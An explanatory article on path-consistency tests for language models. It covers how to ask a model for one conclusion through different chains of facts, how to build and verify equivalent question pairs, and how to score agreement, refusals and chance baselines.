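# Path-consistency tests for language model reasoning

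## What a path-consistency test asks

In a path-consistency test, a researcher asks a language model for one conclusion through two or more chains of facts and checks whether the answers agree. (A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer whatever text it receives, the *prompt*.) Two questions are enough for a small test:

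- What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Summer Olympics?
- What is the capital of the country that contains Uluru?

Both questions are about the capital of Australia, but one describes the country as the host of the Games and the other as the location of Uluru. The correct answer to both is "Canberra", so if a model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. The researcher can tell this without knowing what the capital is, as long as they know that both questions refer to Australia.

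Each question combines two *facts*, each a single link between two things. The Olympic question relies on the facts that Australia hosted the 2000 Games and that Canberra is Australia's capital. A fact used as one step is a *hop*, and the whole chain from question to answer is a *route*. Neither question mentions Australia, so the model has to supply it. Researchers call an unnamed entity that connects two hops the *bridge entity*. The dataset in *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which draws on the public database Wikidata, contains many questions like this, including one about the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship. The first hop leads from Harper to Canada, the bridge entity, and the second leads from Canada to its capital.

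*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function that takes one thing and returns another. With $f$ for the relations, a route of $n$ hops is then

$$e_n = f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(e_0))),$$

where $e_0$ is the thing that the question names, $e_n$ is the answer, and everything in between is a bridge entity. On the Olympic route, $e_0$ is the 2000 Summer Olympics, $f_1$ is "host country", $e_1$ is Australia, $f_2$ is "capital" and $e_2$ is Canberra. The formula describes the facts. Whether a model works through the steps one by one inside, or has stored the combined relation as a single piece, is a separate matter, and a researcher who looks only at the answers can run the test without settling it.

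The same questions can be asked in two settings. In a *closed-book* test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents, search or facts in the prompt. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives on-device applications and privacy-restricted systems as examples of where models have to work this way. In a *facts-given* test, the prompt first states who hosted the Games, where Uluru is and what the capital of Australia is. The setting affects the likely cause of a disagreement. A model that answers "Athens" to the closed-book Olympic question may have the wrong host for the year 2000. When the prompt includes the facts, that explanation is mostly ruled out, and the model more likely made a mistake in selecting or combining them.

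### The definition, and a picture of it

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be routes for which the facts force the same answer. Such routes are *equivalent*. Write $M(r_i)$ for the answer that the model gives to the question built on route $r_i$. The model is *path-consistent* on this set of routes if

$$M(r_i) \sim M(r_j) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $\sim$ stands for "means the same as". "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" therefore agree, although the strings differ.

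The sign $\sim$ comes from *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023), which restates an older and more general requirement that if two prompts are equivalent, $p \sim q$, then the model's responses to them must be equivalent too. The paper also studies a narrower case, compositional consistency, in which the model's own answer to an inner step replaces that step in the prompt. Path consistency falls under the general requirement only if "equivalent" is read loosely, because the two Canberra questions do not mean the same thing in the everyday sense. Chen and colleagues count "4 + 2" as equivalent to its correct answer, "6". On that reading, both Canberra questions are equivalent to "Canberra", and hence to each other, so path consistency is a special case of their definition.

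Mathematicians draw this kind of requirement as a diagram, with a dot for each type of thing and an arrow from one dot to another for each relation. The diagram *commutes* if any two paths with the same start and end give the same result. Spivak and Kent (2011), in *Ologs*, built a scheme that uses such diagrams to record knowledge (an olog is an "ontology log"). One fact they would record this way is that the brother of one's father is one's uncle. One path goes from a person to the father and then to his brother, and the other goes straight from the person to the uncle.

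They give a similar example with named people. One path leads from Cain to his parents, Eve and Adam, and then to the woman in that pair, Eve. The other follows the arrow "has as mother" directly to Eve. If somebody changes an "Eve" to "Steve" in one of the tables behind the diagram, some pair of paths no longer agrees. A path-consistency test looks for errors of this kind in a model's answers by checking whether the paths agree. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on family trees, among other things, and requires different reasoning paths between two members of the tree to give the same result.

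The uncle example doesn't meet Spivak and Kent's requirement that every arrow give exactly one result for each starting point. They reject "a person has a child" as an arrow because a person may have no children or several, and "brother" and "uncle" fail for the same reason. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses relations that may have many results, and replaces equality with inclusion. The uncle example fits that version, since a father's brothers are all uncles but need not be all of the uncles. The stricter rule is the useful one for a test, because if a hop has several correct results, a model can give two different answers that are both right, and the disagreement isn't evidence of a mistake.

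The Canberra pair also differs from the mother diagram, in two ways. The mother diagram holds for every person, because of what the word "mother" means. The Canberra pair holds only because one country happened to host the 2000 Games and to contain Uluru, and with the 2004 Games in the question the answer would be Athens. And the two Canberra routes start from different dots. They meet at Australia and share the last arrow, so one would have to add a common starting dot to get a commuting diagram in the strict sense. Neither difference affects the definition above, which requires only that the facts force a single answer. (A warning for anyone who goes on to read about ologs: Spivak and Kent reserve the word "fact" for the statement that two paths are equivalent, and call a single arrow an "aspect".)

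If a model is to get from Australia to Canberra regardless of how it reached Australia, we would expect its internal representation of Australia to be much the same after a question about the Olympics as after one about Uluru. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this as a basic requirement for multi-hop reasoning and describes an experiment on it. The experimenters replace the representation of a bridge entity at the network's fifth layer with a representation of the same entity from a different one-hop context, then check whether the model still gets the second hop right. Success at this swap rose together with performance on two-hop questions. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if path consistency depended on the network having a single representation of each entity.

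### Consistent answers and correct answers

The condition on the model's answers doesn't require them to be true. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it correctly gets from the Olympics to Australia and from Uluru to Australia, then answers "Sydney" both times, it is path-consistent even though its answer is wrong.

A second model might have the capital right but get the Olympic question wrong, perhaps because Sydney hosted the Games and many texts mention the two together. It answers "Sydney" by the Olympic route and "Canberra" by the Uluru route, so it is inconsistent and right once. A third model might answer "Athens" and "Sydney", which is inconsistent and never right, and a model with no such trouble answers "Canberra" twice. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the test, while the one that had the capital right fails it, so ranking models by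 consistency alone would put the less accurate model above the more accurate one.

The "Sydney" model passes the test because the two routes share their last hop. An error in a shared hop changes both answers in the same way, so no comparison between the answers can reveal it. Lin and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model with a perfectly coherent "world" in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They treat agreement with reality as a separate requirement from consistency. Madhwal and colleagues score the two separately. They compare the model's answer with the reference answer, and they also check whether two of the model's answers make the same claim, true or not.

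### What the test is easily confused with

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some papers define the term to suit their own study, some leave it undefined, and the definitions sometimes contradict each other. The survey distinguishes between varying the input, by giving the model equivalent prompts, and repeating an identical prompt to see how the outputs vary. Path-consistency tests vary the input.

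Paraphrase tests change the wording of a question but keep the information it asks for. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, two on factual knowledge and two on mathematics. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original. They kept the rest only if one model judged that the new version asked for exactly the same information and a second model judged that each version entailed the other. Thirteen models then answered the questions with random sampling switched off. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, so none is at today's frontier. Average accuracy typically changed by five points or less, but for up to about 23% of the questions, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across all the wordings.

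The Canberra pair should fail both of those checks, because the two questions ask for different information and neither entails the other without additional geographical facts. A paraphrase test varies only the wording, while a path-consistency test varies the facts and unavoidably the wording too. Some of the disagreement between two routes may therefore be just the sensitivity to wording that Faghih and colleagues measured. On the factual benchmarks, they compare grades (correct, incorrect, not attempted) rather than the answers themselves, so a model that changed its answer from "Sydney" to "Athens" would count as stable because both answers are incorrect. Under the definition of path consistency, those two answers are a disagreement.

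*Self-consistency decoding* is even further from a path-consistency test, because it is a method for improving answers and doesn't measure anything by itself. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) give the model one prompt containing a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model writes many solutions to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and they take a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 solutions per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

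The vote and a path-consistency test rest on similar ideas. Wang and colleagues suppose that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to arrive at the same answer more often than incorrect ones do, and they too speak of "reasoning paths". But in their method the model chooses the paths, so any two of the 40 solutions may rest on the same facts. If every solution to the Olympic question goes wrong in the same way, the vote returns the wrong city by a large majority. The vote also discards disagreements, which a path-consistency test counts. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2025) later went beyond a simple tally by merging the sampled chains into a graph and computing a confidence score from its structure, but its method still starts from a single question.

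The most confusing case is a method that is itself called "path-consistency" (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which is meant to reduce the computation that self-consistency decoding needs. The model first writes a small batch of solutions. If one answer leads clearly enough, the program takes the first step of a solution that reached it and has the model continue from that step in the next batch. It repeats this with longer openings, so the model has less left to write each time. In experiments with Llama3-8B, a small open model, this reduced the time per question by 7.8% to 40.5%, with accuracy about the same or slightly better. The method would be a poor test of reasoning because the later solutions inherit their first steps from earlier ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that separate routes lead to the same answer.

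"Self-consistency" has an even wider range of meanings, including three that don't involve a vote. Chen and colleagues use it for the absence of contradiction between any two of a model's statements, and Lin and colleagues for relations that combine without contradiction. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), it means that a model applies a concept in the same way when it generates an output and when it later evaluates that output. "Path consistency" also has an older meaning in constraint satisfaction, the branch of computer science that deals with puzzles such as timetables and map colouring. There, a puzzle is path-consistent if, whenever two variables have compatible values, a third variable has some value compatible with both.

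## Writing questions that must have the same answer

To write an item for a path-consistency test, the tester works backwards from the answer. They choose a conclusion, collect facts that lead to it, pick two or more routes through those facts, and write a question for each route. Then they check that the facts guarantee the same answer to every question and that the model has no shortcut to it. The checking takes longer than the writing because two questions can look equivalent when they aren't.

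The conclusion should be short and have one correct value, such as a city or a year. "The main cause of the First World War" is unsuitable because two good answers to it can differ.

A tester can take the facts from a *knowledge graph* like Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can find routes by following links. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023) did this with a collection of Wikidata triples in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*. They drew 50 random entities from each of several popular categories and followed two links from each entity, which gave chains such as "record label" then "founder". They also looked for triangles, where a two-link chain and a single link join the same two things. One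 of their examples is "father" then "spouse", which leads to the same person as "mother".

A triangle like that needs checking before it is used as a pair of routes. A father's spouse may be a stepmother, and if the father has married twice, the chain ends at two people. The graph search shows only that the two routes share at least one person, but the test needs both routes to lead to the same person and no one else.

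Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), who built the CREATE benchmark from Wikidata, have a measure that helps here. Their benchmark asks models for as many good connections as possible between, for example, the racing driver Sebastian Vettel and a partner of Kelly Piquet, so for them a large number of valid paths is the point. To judge how specific a link is, they estimate how many things could stand at each end of it and take the larger number. A path-consistency test needs only the count in the direction of travel, and that count should be one. In the notation used earlier for routes, this means

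$$|\{y : (e_{i-1}, r_i, y) \text{ is true}\}| = 1 \quad \text{for every hop } i.$$

The hop from Uluru to its country passes. The reverse hop, from Australia to a rock it contains, would fail badly. (The condition is a little stricter than necessary. The 2000 Olympics staged football matches in several cities, but they are all in Australia, so a route through "a city that hosted football at the 2000 Games" and then "country" still has only one end.)

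Next, the tester turns each route into a question. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues used a fixed template for each relation, while Wadhwa and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the triples in ordinary English. Templates produce clumsy sentences but preserve the fact, whereas a model writes better sentences but may change the question's meaning. The question mustn't name the bridge entity. Including the phrase "Uluru, in Australia's Northern Territory", for example, would give the tested model the answer to the first hop.

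The last step is to look for shortcuts. One quick check is to delete the starting point from the question. If the model still gives the same answer, it can get that answer from the rest of the question. This check doesn't catch remembered associations between the starting point and the answer, such as Uluru and Canberra. SOCRATES, a dataset of multi-hop questions, is designed to exclude such associations.

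### Four kinds of route pair

The choice of routes determines what a tester can learn from a disagreement. Suppose the tester compares a direct question, "What is the capital of the country that hosted the 2000 Olympics?", with a stepwise version that first asks which country hosted the Games, then asks for the capital of whatever country the model named. A model that wrongly believes the host was Greece should answer "Athens" both times. Both versions require the same knowledge, so this pair isolates the model's ability to combine facts. It is also the easiest pair to make equivalent, provided somebody has verified that the sub-questions together ask the same thing as the original.

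The Olympic and Uluru questions have different entry facts but the same last hop, so comparing them tests only how well the model identifies Australia from a description. Both answers rely on the same information about Australia's capital. This makes a disagreement fairly easy to interpret, but the comparison won't reveal an error about the capital, because both answers will share it. Entry facts are also easy to find, since any landmark or event that belongs to just one country will work. Ten questions with different entry facts give 45 pairs of answers to compare.

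To expose a wrong belief about the capital, the tester needs a route that doesn't depend on that belief. "In which city does the High Court of Australia sit?" leads to Canberra through a single fact about the court, which the Olympic route doesn't use. A model that mistakes Sydney for the capital but places the court correctly will contradict itself. However, the error could be in any of three facts (the host, the capital or the court). The tester also has to know that the court sits in the capital, which is true of Australia but not of every country.

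Even then, a model may use the same belief on two routes that were designed to share no fact. If it doesn't know where Australia's High Court sits, it may guess the capital, because top courts usually sit there. A false belief that Sydney is the capital then affects both answers, so they match and the model passes. A tester can check for this kind of guessing by asking about countries where a top court sits outside the capital. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court sits in Karlsruhe, so a model that answers "Berlin" is probably guessing.

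The remaining kind of pair belongs to the facts-given setting. Both prompts supply the same facts, but the tester changes the order in which the model reads or combines them. In the simplest version, one prompt gives the location of Uluru before the capital of Australia and the other gives the capital first. With a longer chain, the tester can also vary which facts the model combines first. If Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Dora, the model can first work out that Anna is older than Carl or that Ben is older than Dora. Either way, it should conclude that Anna is older than Dora. Missing knowledge can't explain a disagreement, so these pairs test the model's procedure separately from its knowledge.

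Reordering is one of eight transformations in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026). *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on software that rewrites logic problems, groups it with other changes to the premises. The six models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, contradicted themselves on 16.33% of the pairs in this category, compared with 33.78% when the software rewrote the conclusion. Reordering therefore seems to be one of the milder changes, though far from harmless. Careless reordering can inflate the contradiction rate, because the meaning is preserved only if every sentence can stand alone. For example, "Uluru is in Australia. Its capital is Canberra" stops making sense when the sentences are swapped.

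### How equivalence fails

The High Court has its seat in Canberra but also holds hearings in other Australian cities, so "Brisbane" could be a defensible answer to a question about where it "sits". Asking where the court "has its seat" is safer. The same problem arises with other relations that have several values. For example, Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein can each be called a capital of South Africa.

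Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, met the same problem with the Cinémathèque de Tanger, which has three founders. Li accepted any of them as correct. That works for a test of accuracy, but in a path-consistency test, answers naming different founders would still count as a disagreement.

Facts also change with time. The High Court moved to Canberra only in 1980, so a question about its location in 1975 has a different answer. Wikidata can also be out of date. Li found that it still listed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model may have learned from texts written before and after a move, so it can give a different city on each route. Including a date in both questions helps, but using facts that can't change, such as the host of the 2000 Games, is better.

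Ambiguous names were the most common fault in Li's questions. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could be about the town in Connecticut or a county. "Norwich" could be in Vermont or England, and "Madonna and Child" is the title of dozens of paintings. In a path-consistency test, one question may contain a detail that shows which Norwich is meant while the other doesn't, and a model can then answer correctly about two different places. Li fixed ambiguous questions by adding an identifying detail from some part of the Wikidata entry other than the answer, as in "Who painted the 1522 painting 'The Virgin of Carmel'?" The added detail can also make a question easier. About 30% of the repaired candidates at the most obscure level belonged two levels lower, so it makes sense to give both routes about the same amount of help.

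Questions about disputed facts are harder to repair. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which was then in the Russian Empire and is now the capital of Poland. A model could answer "the Russian Empire" when asked for her country of birth and "Poland" when asked which country contains her birthplace. The tester can avoid this disagreement by asking for the city, which nobody disputes, or for the present-day country. Li's catalogue has a similar case in Mount Ashley, in South Georgia, which Wikidata puts in the United Kingdom although it belongs to a separate overseas territory. The question about Loaita Cay in the Spratly Islands has no such easy fix because China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim the cay, and Li dropped the question.

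### How often it happens

Li originally wrote the questions to estimate the size of language models from the number of obscure facts they know. The full set has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. After a first evaluation, Li audited the Wikidata questions at the three hardest levels and sorted the faults into five classes: errors in Wikidata, errors in Li's own extraction program, ambiguous questions, contested facts, and facts with several valid answers.

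About 12% of those questions had an ambiguous name. When Li looked for replacements among more varied types of fact, between 33% and 46% of the candidates failed a check against other web sources. The failures depended heavily on the type of fact:

| Type of fact | Share that passed a web check | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth of a river | 100% | none |
| Founding year | about 95% | date from the wrong field |
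| Founder | 75% | an organisation in place of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | the bronze foundry in place of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | the author of the story in place of the screenplay |
| Headquarters | 25% | out of date |

These percentages are rough. Li made only about 120 web checks, so some rows must be based on a handful of cases, and the entities were deliberately obscure. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its counts don't always match. It reports auditing 557 questions, but its breakdown has 557 Wikidata questions across all seven levels and only 341 at the hardest three. The audit led to 119 changes (64 rewordings, 51 replacements and 4 corrected answers), which is about a fifth or about a third of the questions, depending on which total is right. Some of the replacements were also meant to add variety. Even so, a tester who wants to use company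 headquarters should look up every one.

The effect of such errors depends on whether the two routes share facts. If they share their last hop, an error in that hop does no harm, because both questions still ask for the capital of the same country. Only the two entry facts have to be correct. If each is correct 95% of the time, independently of the other, about 90% of the pairs are sound. If two-hop routes share no fact, all four facts have to be correct, and only 81% of the pairs are sound. With facts that are correct 75% of the time, the figures are 56% and 32%. Even a model that knew everything would seem to contradict itself on an unsound pair, so a test full of such pairs would mostly measure the quality of Wikidata.

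### What the checks catch and what they cost

*Invariance benchmarks* put the same problem in several forms and count how often a model's answer stays the same. Their makers must also ensure that the forms are equivalent. *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, presents each of 1,200 starting problems, across 16 tasks, in four forms. It holds the variants to a "strict invariance contract", which could mean anything from a formal proof to one person's reading. Most of the 15 models tested were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of the problems, and the best on more than 48%. Humans were fully consistent on more than 98%, which is some indirect evidence that few of the variants had different answers.

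For logic problems, a tester can come much closer to guaranteeing that two questions have the same answer. In *LGMT*, the paper behind the software mentioned above, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) write a problem as formulas and then apply a law of logic. "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and the same conclusions follow from both. They contrast this with swapping words, which can change the correct answer. If "My car has four wheels" becomes "My vehicle has four wheels", the conclusion "I own a car" no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer.

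The software also lets users add rewriting rules, which it tests on five sample problems using Z3, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent. This costs almost nothing because it happens before any request to a paid model, but five samples can't show that a rule is always safe. The bigger risk is in translating the new formula back into English, so a second model compares each rewritten sentence with its formula. Running the finished test costs more, with 6,182 requests and about ten million tokens (word fragments) for each model. A solver can confirm that two routes lead to the same answer if the recorded facts are true, but someone still has to look up those facts, such as who hosted the 2000 Games.

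In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) check reworded mathematical theorems with algebra software where it applies, have an expert read every rewording that unpacks a definition, and then run an audit with nine models. They suspect a rewording if at least six of the models accept the original theorem but reject the reworded one. The audit cost less than $10. In one family of rewordings, it flagged the same 7 of 15 items as human annotators had. GPT-4o, which wrote these items, had typically put "if and only if" into a theorem that holds in only one direction. A similar audit of MathCheck, a published benchmark, found 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

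Human checks can also be unreliable. The two annotators read 30 items, and their agreement was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had to settle their disagreements by discussion.

The model audit is easy to copy, but in a path-consistency test it should be used only to choose which items a person rechecks. Models learn from much the same texts and can share a misconception. If most of them answer "Sydney" to the Olympic question and "Canberra" to the Uluru question, the audit will flag a valid pair. Deleting that pair would remove an inconsistency the test is meant to measure. Li's automatic filter carries the same risk. It dropped any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't, about 15% of the candidates.

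### A checklist for one item

1. Write each route as a chain of triples. Do all the chains end at the same thing?
2. At each hop, count the correct results. If there are several, does the next hop bring them back together? If not, reword the question or drop it.
3. Could any of the facts change? Add a date to both questions, or choose a finished event.
4. Search for each name. If two things share it, add a detail that reveals neither the bridge entity nor the answer.
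5. Could an informed person defend a different answer, for instance because of a moved border or a second founder?
6. Look up the entry facts in a source other than the knowledge graph. If the routes share no fact, look up all of them.
7. Mark any fact that the routes share, since the test can't detect a wrong belief about it.
8. In a facts-given item, read each sentence alone. Does it still make sense after a change of order?
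9. Delete the starting point from each question. Does the model still give the same answer?
10. Give the questions to someone who hasn't seen the routes, with reference works at hand. If they come back with two answers, repair the item before any model sees it.

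## Scoring agreement and setting the baseline

After a model has answered both questions of a pair, the tester compares each answer with the correct one, then compares the two answers with each other. Every pair ends up with one of four outcomes. The table shows them for an imaginary model that has answered 100 pairs:

| Outcome | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Canberra, Canberra | 70 |
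| One right | Canberra, Sydney | 18 |
| Both wrong, same answer | Sydney, Sydney | 8 |
| Both wrong, different answers | Athens, Sydney | 4 |

Three scores follow from these counts:

- The *agreement rate* is the share of pairs with matching answers, right or wrong: (70 + 8)/100 = 78%.
- The *share right on all routes* is 70/100 = 70%.
- *Agreement where at least one route is right* is 70/(70 + 18), or about 80%.

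The agreement rate counts shared mistakes as successes. The share right on all routes doesn't, but it is a strict form of accuracy and treats "Sydney, Sydney" and "Athens, Sydney" alike. Agreement where at least one route is right estimates how often a model that can reach the answer by one route also reaches it by the other. But a very ignorant model can score 100% on this measure, for example by getting 5 pairs fully right and being wrong on both routes of the other 95. It's best to publish the four counts, since anyone can compute all three scores from them.

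Some benchmarks use a version of the share of problems that a model gets right on every route. *VAR-MATH* (2025) changes the numbers in a mathematics problem to make several variants. Its loose score is the average accuracy over the variants, and its strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every variant. An agreement rate would make no sense there because the variants can have different answers.

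With more than two routes, the tester also has to decide how to count partial agreement. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, use the share of answers that equal the most frequent one. This share isn't comparable to the agreement rate between pairs. If four of five answers are "Canberra", the share is 80%, but the agreement rate is 60% because only 6 of the 10 possible pairs match. On grade-school mathematics, every model they tested scored above 0.9 on this share when only the order of the worked examples in the prompt changed. Scores were lower when the model reworded the problem and lowest when the problem appeared in different languages.

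### Refusals

A model may also reply "I don't know". Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, faced a similar problem when they compared methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge. For each question, a method either accepts that the model knows the answer or rejects it, and they wanted to know how far two sets of such decisions overlap. Their measures can be adapted to refusals. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the items that the model answers on each route, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the items that it refuses. Then

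$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{rej}} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|},$$

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". *Decision consistency* is the share of all items that the model either answers on both routes or refuses on both.

Suppose a model answers both questions in 80 of 100 pairs, refuses both in 5, and refuses exactly one in 15. Decision consistency is 85% and the overlap of answered items is 80/95, or 84%. The overlap of refused items is only 5/20, or 25%. The model is quite erratic about when to refuse, but the first two figures are still high because refusals are rare. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when they inserted stray spaces into questions for Mistral-7B, a small open model. One detection method had a decision consistency of 93% and an overlap of rejected questions of 25%.

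If 72 of the 80 fully answered pairs match, the agreement rate depends on how the tester scores refusals. It is 90% if the tester drops every pair with a refusal, 72% if any refusal counts as a failure to agree, and 77% if a pair with two refusals counts as agreement.

A refusal is never right, so it lowers the share right on all routes if the pair stays in the count. If the tester drops the pair, a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. Agreement where at least one route is right is harder to score when the model answers "Canberra" on one route and refuses on the other. The model hasn't contradicted itself, but it hasn't shown that it can use both routes. A tester can record such pairs as a separate outcome and report agreement on answered pairs alongside the share of pairs answered, so readers can see how refusals affected the results.

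### Disagreement when the routes make no difference

The agreement rate also falls when a model can recall fewer facts, even if the choice of route doesn't affect the model. We can estimate the size of this drop using a two-hop route and a three-hop route that share no facts, assuming that the model recalls each fact correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong.

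The two-hop route needs two correct facts, so the model gets it right with probability $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ and wrong with probability 0.0975. The three-hop route is right with probability $0.95^3 = 0.8574$ and wrong with probability 0.1426. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9025 × 0.8574 | 77.4% |
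| Only the two-hop route right | 0.9025 × 0.1426 | 12.9% |
| Only the three-hop route right | 0.0975 × 0.8574 | 8.4% |
| Both wrong | 0.0975 × 0.1426 | 1.4% |

If exactly one answer is right, the two answers must differ, which happens in 21.2% of pairs. If both are wrong, they may or may not match, so total disagreement is between 21.2% and 22.6%. More than a fifth of the pairs disagree because there are five facts to get wrong, even though the model recalls every fact equally well on both routes and never makes a mistake in combining them. With 99% recall, disagreement would be about 5%, so a model that knows more looks more consistent for that reason alone.

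The expected disagreement also depends on which routes are compared. At 95% recall, two two-hop routes with no shared fact would disagree on about 18% of pairs. If they share the last hop, only the two entry facts matter, and the figure is at most about 10%. The same model would therefore disagree with itself almost twice as often when the routes share no facts.

In a real test, the tester doesn't know the recall rate for each fact but can measure accuracy on each route and multiply the two. If a model is right on 90% of items by one route and 86% by the other, it would be right by both on about 77% if the errors were independent. An observed figure of 84% would mean that the errors tend to fall on the same items. This is quite likely, since some conclusions are hard to reach by any route because they involve obscure things.

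### FormInv and its two baselines

Thomas and Thomas made this comparison for reworded mathematical theorems in FormInv, whose audit of faulty rewordings came up earlier. Their main experiment has 50 theorems with about six rewordings each, 366 statements in all. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each statement TRUE or FALSE. The experiment is a paraphrase test because it varies the wording but not the facts. Its methods are still useful here, although its percentages don't directly measure path consistency.

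Their raw consistency score is the share of theorems that a model gets right in every wording or, in the terms used here, the share right on all routes. It ranged from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, while accuracy on single statements ranged only from 86.0% to 96.4%. They describe Haiku as answering half of its theorems inconsistently, but the score also counts consistent wrong answers as failures. All the theorems are true, so a model that called every version of one false would be consistent and still get no credit.

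A 10-point gap in accuracy became a 32-point gap in consistency, mostly because the accuracies on each wording multiply. With six wordings and independent errors, a model with 86.0% accuracy would get all six right about 40% of the time ($0.86^6$), and one with 96.4% accuracy about 80% of the time. Thomas and Thomas made the comparison more carefully. They randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong marks across all the statements and recomputed the score, repeating this 10,000 times per model. This keeps a model's accuracy the same but removes any correlation between its results on different wordings of the same theorem. The predicted gap between the models was 40.3 points, more than the 32.0 they observed.

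The observed scores were on average about 9 points above the shuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. Failures therefore cluster by theorem, so a model that gets one wording wrong is more likely to get another wrong. This doesn't show that the models ignore wording. If they did, each theorem would be entirely right or entirely wrong, and consistency would equal accuracy. Haiku would then score 86%, but it scored 50%, which is much closer to the 40% that independent errors would give.

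Thomas and Thomas define the *Conditional Inconsistency Rate* to separate sensitivity to wording from ignorance. Of the theorems a model gets right in the original wording, it is the share that the model gets wrong in at least one rewording that passed their audit. On the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, the rate was 4.7% (2 theorems) for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% (18 theorems) for Haiku. On a larger set, with 84 such theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%. The larger set contains the original 50 theorems, so this is only a partial replication, although they call the set independent.

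The abstract of Thomas and Thomas on the conference website describes the rate as largely orthogonal to accuracy. The full text is rightly more cautious, because the two have a rank correlation of −0.57, so more accurate models tend to flip less. The multiplication problem still affects the rate, though the full text argues that the rate is immune to it. The rate does remove differences in which theorems the models know, but a single failure among six rewordings counts as a flip, so small differences in the failure rate per rewording produce larger differences in the flip rate. If each rewording failed independently 3% of the time, about 17% of theorems would flip, and at 13%, about 57% would.

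Since the theorems are all true, a model could score well by always answering TRUE, so Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each one by making a small change, such as dropping a condition. On the mixed set, Sonnet and Haiku had balanced accuracies of 93.2% and 89.3%, compared with 50% for always answering TRUE. Thomas and Thomas also collected eight answers per statement, with some randomness in the sampling, to see whether the flips were noise. Most flips were repeatable. Haiku reliably failed a rewording on 35.4% of the theorems it got right, compared with 37.5% when every flip is counted. For Sonnet, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%.

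A path-consistency test can use the shuffling, the repeated answers and the idea of conditioning on a model's knowledge, but it has to check that knowledge differently. Getting a theorem right in one wording shows that a model has learned the theorem, whereas answering the Olympic question correctly doesn't show whether it has learned where Uluru is. To attribute a later disagreement to the route, the tester has to ask about each hop separately and keep only the items for which the model answers every hop correctly.

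### Rerun disagreement

Models can also contradict themselves when the prompt stays the same. They usually choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0, a model always takes its highest-scoring word. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, describes the remaining variation as limited to the few items where a model scores two options almost equally. A single switch between such options can change the rest of a long answer.

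The temperature setting isn't always available. GPT-5 doesn't let users change it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). DeepSeek's R1 accepts a temperature value but ignores it. When *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) put the same question to R1 twice at a nominal temperature of 0, the final answers matched, but the derivations differed word by word.

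*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies of repeated runs. The researchers tested 12 models with direct prompts, and ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The strategies included step-by-step reasoning, voting over several solutions, and searching through a tree of partial solutions. Each combination ran 30 times on six tasks. On one of these, a set of multi-hop questions called HotpotQA, the best strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each strategy once would fairly often have ranked the two in the wrong order.

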